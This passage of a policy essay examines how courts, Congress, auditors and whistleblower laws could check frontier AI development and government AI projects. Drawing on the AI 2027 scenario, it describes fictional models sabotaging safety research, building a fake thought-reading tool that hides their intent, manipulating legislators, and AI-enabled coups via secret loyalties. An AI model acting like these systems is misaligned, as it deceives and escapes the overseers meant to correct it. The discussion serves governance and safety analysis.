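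Private auditors are safer from the president but depend on the company they audit for their fees. The June draft from Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte dealt with part of this problem by having a federal agency license the auditors. The auditors would assess whether a company's precautions were adequate, as well as whether it followed its own rules. The draft didn't force the company to obey the auditors, but an aide to Trahan said the final bill would, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The revised FRONTIER Act still sets no binding federal safety standards.

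Under Anthropic's bill, an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The judge could order the suspension only if the model might foreseeably cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

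A judge would protect companies from arbitrary shutdowns, and courts can act fast at the government's request, as they did against *The Progressive*. But the standard would be hard to meet with evidence like that in AI 2027, where researchers see troubling signs that their colleagues call inconclusive. The bill also forbids every other agency and officer to suspend a model, so it would restrain the government about as much as it would companies. Charlie Bullock, who also analyzed the Defense Production Act dispute, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

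Amodei's plan goes further than his company's bill because it would let the government block training as well as release. It also includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This may be its most useful feature for courts and Congress, because the wait would begin automatically, without proof that the model was dangerous. In AI 2027, the wait would have held back Agent-5 until about the end of the year. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). A law written by the leading companies could indeed burden smaller rivals more.

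The SAFE AI Act draft would put permanent government evaluators inside companies. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had proposed something similar, modeled on the resident inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. Inspectors who work at a site every day depend less on what the company chooses to send them. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, longer than the time between the first briefing of officials and the loss of control in the AI 2027 scenario.

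In July 2026 the Trump administration was weighing another model, an industry-backed regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates stockbrokers, does. The president presumably couldn't fire a private body's staff directly, but he could influence it through the SEC, whose members he can probably dismiss after *Slaughter*.

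### Would the rules bind the government's own project?

All five proposals are mainly about companies. A company that built models under a government contract would probably remain covered, unless the law exempted national-security work. A government-run laboratory probably wouldn't be covered, because courts generally presume that a law regulating a "person" doesn't include the federal government. The Supreme Court applied that presumption to the Postal Service in a 2019 patent case.

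The threshold in Anthropic's framework also suggests that it was written for companies. The framework would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A government laboratory could easily spend that much, but Congress would have to specify that the law covers such laboratories and name someone other than their superiors to enforce it.

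In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers the case these bills leave out, in which the government directly controls a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. She proposes seven safeguards based on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but takes no position on whether the project should exist.

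Technical teams would report to the project's leaders every quarter. They would also report whenever the effective computing power behind a model grew by a set amount or a model showed an ability listed in advance. The thresholds for reporting would be well below those for a pause, to leave time to react. Urgent warnings would go through a system like the one American intelligence agencies set up in 1959, which cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

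Both leaders and technical staff could call an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, and auditors would check how well managers were controlling it. An employee who disagreed could have a representative argue the case anonymously, and the process would have to end in a decision. Other staff would plan for crises with foreign rivals, study ways to verify an international agreement, and limit how much research AI systems could do by themselves.

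Most of these safeguards could be internal rules created by presidential order, which the same president or the next can usually cancel, as Trump did with President Biden's reporting requirement. The pause thresholds, the risk team and the dissent process could all disappear this way. The emergency messages would probably survive, because any president would want the information, but they don't restrain the president.

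The board is different because Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give it legal authority to approve or reject new training runs, so a president couldn't abolish it by order. But she published the design nine months before *Slaughter*, and a president could now probably fire the board's members, since running a government project is an executive task.

Congress could partly solve this with the quorum rule. The law could prohibit any new training run without the votes of, say, five Senate-confirmed members, and disallow temporary replacements. A president who fired two of them would then halt new training runs until the Senate confirmed their successors, a delay that a cautious Congress would want. The president might claim that his authority over the military let him ignore the rule, and someone with standing would have to challenge him. Congress could strengthen the rule by also forbidding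 the project to spend money on unapproved training.

Whistleblower protections would survive too, if Congress put them in a statute. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting employees who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, instead of requiring them to identify a "substantial and specific danger". That would help an engineer who sees warning signs but can't prove the danger. It would help less if officials revoked the engineer's security clearance, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that the board hearing federal employees' appeals can't review the reasons for such a decision.

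### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

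Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. He answered that talking to METR was his job. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Either account could be wholly or partly true. An AI company has good reasons to control sensitive information, since a leak could help thieves or foreign spies, and working with an outside evaluator doesn't entitle an employee to share everything. But a company could also apply a legitimate policy more strictly to people who cause it trouble. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened here because the dispute is about information that OpenAI considers sensitive.

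The effect on outside evaluators may be similar in both cases. An evaluator can test the model it receives, but it needs employees to tell it how the company trained that model, which tests failed and whether a stronger version exists. If employees think they could lose their jobs over a badly judged message to an evaluator, they will probably send fewer messages and have a lawyer check the ones they send. The evaluator might not notice, because a cautious answer looks much like a complete one.

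Anthropic's bill would protect whistleblowers, but most such laws cover reports to the government or to managers. California's 2025 law on advanced AI works roughly this way, so it might not protect an employee who talks to a private evaluator such as METR. A law could instead treat registered evaluators as official recipients of reports, so that an employee who answered their questions truthfully would have the same protection as one who went to a regulator.

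In one of their scenarios, Wasil and colleagues describe a related gap. A few employees at a leading company fear that its new system threatens national security, but they don't know whom in the government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper recommends a hotline staffed by people who understand AI emergencies, and regular government interviews with employees at the leading companies. Because everyone attends routine interviews, a manager who later learned of a warning couldn't easily tell who had given it.

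## What advanced AI would change about these checks

In the cases from 1942 to 2026, people gave the orders, did the work and decided whether to object. Advanced AI could make that history a poor guide. Research might move faster than hearings and appeals, and overseers might not understand the systems they inspect. AI might also replace the officials who refuse orders, and legislators might come to depend on the AI they are supposed to control. But a large AI project still needs buildings, electricity and money, which are hard to hide.

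### Research that outruns the courts

In AI 2027, a story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each working about 60 times as fast as a person. At that speed, each copy could do nine years of thinking in the 55 days that the steel case took. Worried researchers in the story tell the Oversight Committee that years of progress are happening in weeks.

The work still done by people limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. Automating 90 percent of the work would make it ten times as fast, and the 25-fold speedup in AI 2027 would require automating 96 percent. Courts might therefore keep up with a half-automated laboratory but fall behind quickly once AI took over the last human tasks.

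Courts' slowness is a much bigger problem for final rulings than for emergency orders. Judges acted within a day against *The Progressive* and for the Venezuelans in Texas, and a judge could order a company to pause a training run just as fast. But someone with standing would have to know about the run, and the judge would have to believe that waiting was dangerous.

Officials can also remove steps that would give others time to object. *Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026) criticizes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy for treating security approvals, testing and contracting rules as obstacles and letting a new Barrier Removal Board waive them.

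### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks secrecy and AI will make each other's problems worse. She explains in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that national-security decisions are already one black box, because classification hides them from most people. An AI system is often another, because its users and even its programmers generally can't tell why it made a particular recommendation. So an official with every necessary clearance might still not understand a decision based on its recommendation.

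The Miller Center's book excerpt *Losing public law values* says government lawyers would struggle to trace the data a contractor used to train an AI model, so they might not know whether an agency had collected some of it without a required warrant. It also says engineers would gain influence because they choose which outcomes a system favors, often without legal training. It would be harder to hold anyone responsible for mistakes, since the agency, the contractor and the engineers could blame each other.

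Overseers have had trouble with technology much simpler than advanced AI. Deeks notes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the surveillance court. In 2003 Senator Rockefeller couldn't consult an expert about the NSA's program, but an NSA engineer could have explained it to him. There may be nobody who can fully explain a large AI model.

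Deeks wants Congress to regulate high-risk national-security AI with a statute modeled on the one for covert action, and to create a joint committee on AI with permanent staff. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, the Brennan Center's Faiza Patel (2025) argues that notifying Congress would be difficult in practice, because notification rules assume separate events, such as one covert operation, while an AI system that helps run a battlefield may operate continuously. Congress would have to define which of the system's decisions must be reported to it.

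Patel also doubts Deeks's suggestion that technology companies could restrain the agencies, because the companies have pushed hard for military AI. Seven months after Patel wrote this, Anthropic did try to restrain the Pentagon, which turned to Anthropic's competitors instead. Deeks herself expects Congress to take only small steps unless there is a major crisis, according to Carnegie Mellon University's account of her March 2026 talk.

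The opacity of AI models matters less in some disputes than in others. A judge can decide whether a statute lets the president seize a data center without knowing how a model works. Human officials' reasoning is also hard to discern, and testers can put a model through the same situation thousands of times, which they can't do with an official.

Such tests are useful only if the model behaves the same way afterward. In the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading its own thoughts. The tool is accurate in every test case, but it falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

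### Staff who can say no

Comey's refusal to approve the NSA program led to changes within eight days, and the public eventually learned about the program through Thomas Tamm's leak. In *Liberty by Design*, Jordan Fisher (2025) calls this kind of human resistance an "implicit guardrail" and warns that it would disappear from an institution run entirely by AI.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this argument. Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse. Once AI can do their jobs, a leader could replace them with systems loyal to the leader alone. An insider at an AI company could also plant a secret loyalty in a model that the government later adopts. And a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking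 and weapons design.

This danger doesn't depend on misalignment. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that an AI that perfectly obeys someone staging a coup would still be catastrophic. AI companies may not notice the misuse, because government contracts often prohibit them from keeping any data.

People probably refuse orders less often than the argument implies. Soldiers carried out the removal of Japanese Americans in 1942, and NSA employees ran the warrantless surveillance program for years. A coup would also need soldiers or robots on the streets, and armies will probably take much longer to automate than offices. Until armies are automated, people could still refuse to fight, or could cut off a data center's power.

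One commenter on the coups report added that a leader who used AI to seize power would have to trust it when few people were left to control it. A misaligned system could then keep the power for itself. This risk might discourage a careful leader, but it makes an attempt by a careless one even more dangerous for everyone else.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI replaces officials, it could perhaps also refuse the orders they would have refused. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law require AI agents in high-stakes roles to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would serve its boss loyally but refuse illegal orders. The paper calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", because it would obey the law only when getting caught might hurt its boss.

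A prison warden who illegally withholds a prisoner's medicine can be sued for damages. If an AI warden tricks the staff into withholding it, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the AI isn't a legal person, the staff didn't know, and the state may be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues, who give this example, conclude that only law-following agents should hold such jobs.

The idea is close to current practice, since OpenAI already instructs its models, in its published rules, to comply with applicable laws. But models differ greatly in how well they comply. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant and gave them an environmental regulation and a list of suppliers. The certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Under identical conditions, the models' compliance rates differed by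 as much as 46 percentage points. Some obeyed the rule however it was worded, while others broke it when the penalty was low or the wording didn't sound like a command.

Better training might fix that, but it wouldn't settle whose interpretation of the law the AI should follow. The president can interpret the law for the whole executive branch, usually through the Office of Legal Counsel. In 2001 that office declared the NSA's program lawful in a secret opinion, and an AI that accepted the opinion would have kept collecting. Congress could tell the AI to reject such opinions, but O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that this might intrude on the president's authority.

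O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the AI could instead predict how a court would rule. This would have helped in 2001 if the AI had considered the steel case, which the opinion left out. But many rules that bind the executive branch never reach a court, so the AI would have few rulings on which to base its predictions. Following the courts could also give a single judge control over every government AI in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues would reduce that risk by sending such disputes first to a panel of randomly chosen judges.

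An AI that always obeyed the law would also be a poor whistleblower, since leaking classified information is usually a crime. Tamm broke the rules when he called the New York Times to reveal a program that the president's lawyers had called legal. A law-following AI might have refused to run that program, but it wouldn't have leaked it. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that language models already refuse to help people evade rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate.

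Law-following AI seems more promising as a defense against lawless officials than against a misaligned model. OpenBrain's written rules for Agent-1, an early model, include "don't break the law", but a later model, Agent-4, ignores the rules it finds inconvenient. Threatening such a system with punishment may not work either. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that an AI's motives may differ greatly from a person's, and that people may be unable to disable an AI more capable than they are.

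### Legislators who depend on the system

By December 2027 in the scenario, the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5, and nearly everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. Politicians who refuse to use it lose to rivals who do. Agent-5 slants its advice and quietly trades favors, telling one official what a senator wants and proposing a deal. Within months, these users rely on it both as a work tool and as a close friend.

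This assumes that Agent-5 is far more persuasive than any human adviser, that nearly all important officials use it, and that nobody can find solid evidence that it is manipulating them. Kokotajlo and colleagues also assume it has little competition, whereas a senator today can compare answers from several companies' models and ask staff, lobbyists and colleagues what they think.

Researchers have measured much smaller effects. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 percent of the cases where one did better than the other. Without those facts, it did about as well as a person.

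*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make its claims less accurate. The experiments involved short conversations with ordinary people, so they don't show how far a much stronger model could sway a legislator over several months. A legislator might be easier or harder to persuade than the people tested.

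Reliance on AI is harder to measure, but a study of doctors suggests that it can weaken skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22 percent of patients, down from 28 percent before the clinics had AI. Other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop. If legislators' staff lost skills in a similar way, Congress could become dependent on an AI system even if the system manipulated no one.

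### Buildings, money and voters

An AI project's software may be secret and develop quickly, but its data centers are hard to hide and slow to build. AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that by late 2025 has spent $100 billion on data centers across the country. They draw two gigawatts, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. A real project on that scale needs investors, electricity, permits and thousands of construction workers. Problems with any of these can delay it, and many of the people involved can talk to a reporter or a member of Congress.

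Neighbors can object too, and someone whose well runs dry because of a data center has standing to sue. The research group Data Center Watch counted $64 billion worth of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025.

Private ownership helps, as it did in 1952, because an unwilling owner can sue immediately. But it can also move decisions out of public view. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) argues that when the government depends on private AI, procurement contracts end up setting policy that Congress and the civil service used to make. OpenBrain's contract with the Pentagon sets policy in this way throughout the scenario *AI 2027*.

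People could see the Manhattan Project's buildings without learning their purpose, and a data center training a dangerous model looks the same from outside as one serving email. Local objections also work best before construction ends. A project that already has its chips could train several more models while a court considered objections to its next building.

The public is another source of resistance. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI, and a tenth said they were more excited than concerned. In AI 2027, public pressure helps produce the vote for a slowdown in one ending but fails to produce a treaty in the other. The Oversight Committee votes in October 2027, more than a year before the next federal election, so voters couldn't remove anyone in time. They could still call their representatives, who would be thinking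 about that election.

### Overseers with AI of their own

Fisher proposes countering an automated executive branch by giving legislators and judges AI as well, with people still in charge. An AI could read every log from a training run, compare an agency's testimony with its records, or draft an emergency motion overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues add that people may eventually need trusted AI systems to evaluate untrusted ones.

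AI 2027 gives some support to the idea that AI can help monitor other AI. In its scenario, an older model, Agent-3, helps catch Agent-4 sabotaging safety research, even though Agent-4 is much smarter. The humans get this evidence in time to act, but in the race ending they choose to keep using Agent-4. The monitoring later fails, partly because Agent-5 designed much of it.

Congress and the courts have begun using AI, with mixed results. In September 2025, House leaders announced that thousands of staff would get access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A month later, two federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing serious errors. The judges had withdrawn the orders after lawyers noticed the mistakes, which shows that opponents in a lawsuit can catch some AI errors. A secret proceeding with only the government's lawyers present would lack that protection.

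Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* warns that the federal government is adopting AI more slowly than private companies, which could leave overseers unable to keep up. It also warns against rushing, because someone could exploit a badly chosen system to undermine the government's independence. Congress could reduce that risk by using models from several developers and keeping staff who can work without them. Neither precaution would help much if every available model were misaligned in the same way.

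### Asking Congress first

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes requiring the government to get permission before using AI for its most dangerous functions, a requirement modeled on Senate confirmation of senior officials. If one AI system could do the work of a whole department, its design would matter at least as much as who runs the department.

Under the plan, Congress would first ban AI from certain uses, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. To get an exception, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its test results and the people allowed to use it. Both chambers, not just the Senate as the title suggests, would then have to pass an ordinary law approving the exception. A rule that let the Senate decide alone would probably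 be unconstitutional under the *Chadha* ruling.

Officials who willfully broke the ban, and companies that helped them, could face civil and criminal penalties. Congress could give an approval an expiry date, or have it end automatically if an agency ignored the conditions. Congress would also get a new office of AI experts to judge the proposals, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties, because O'Keefe doesn't want it to rely on experts who work for the president.

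Congress may be too divided to judge complicated technology, which could delay useful systems for years. O'Keefe admits this concern is reasonable, but thinks automating the executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous. The potential for delay also makes the plan a strong check, because either chamber could block a deployment by doing nothing.

The plan would do less to stop a project like OpenBrain's. Its ban covers the government's use of AI, not a company's research, and O'Keefe wants Congress to approve testing and development in advance so that agencies have something to propose. OpenBrain could therefore have trained Agent-5 and used it internally without asking anyone. Congress could extend the ban to training the most powerful models, but it would have to do so before the president had a project to defend with a veto.
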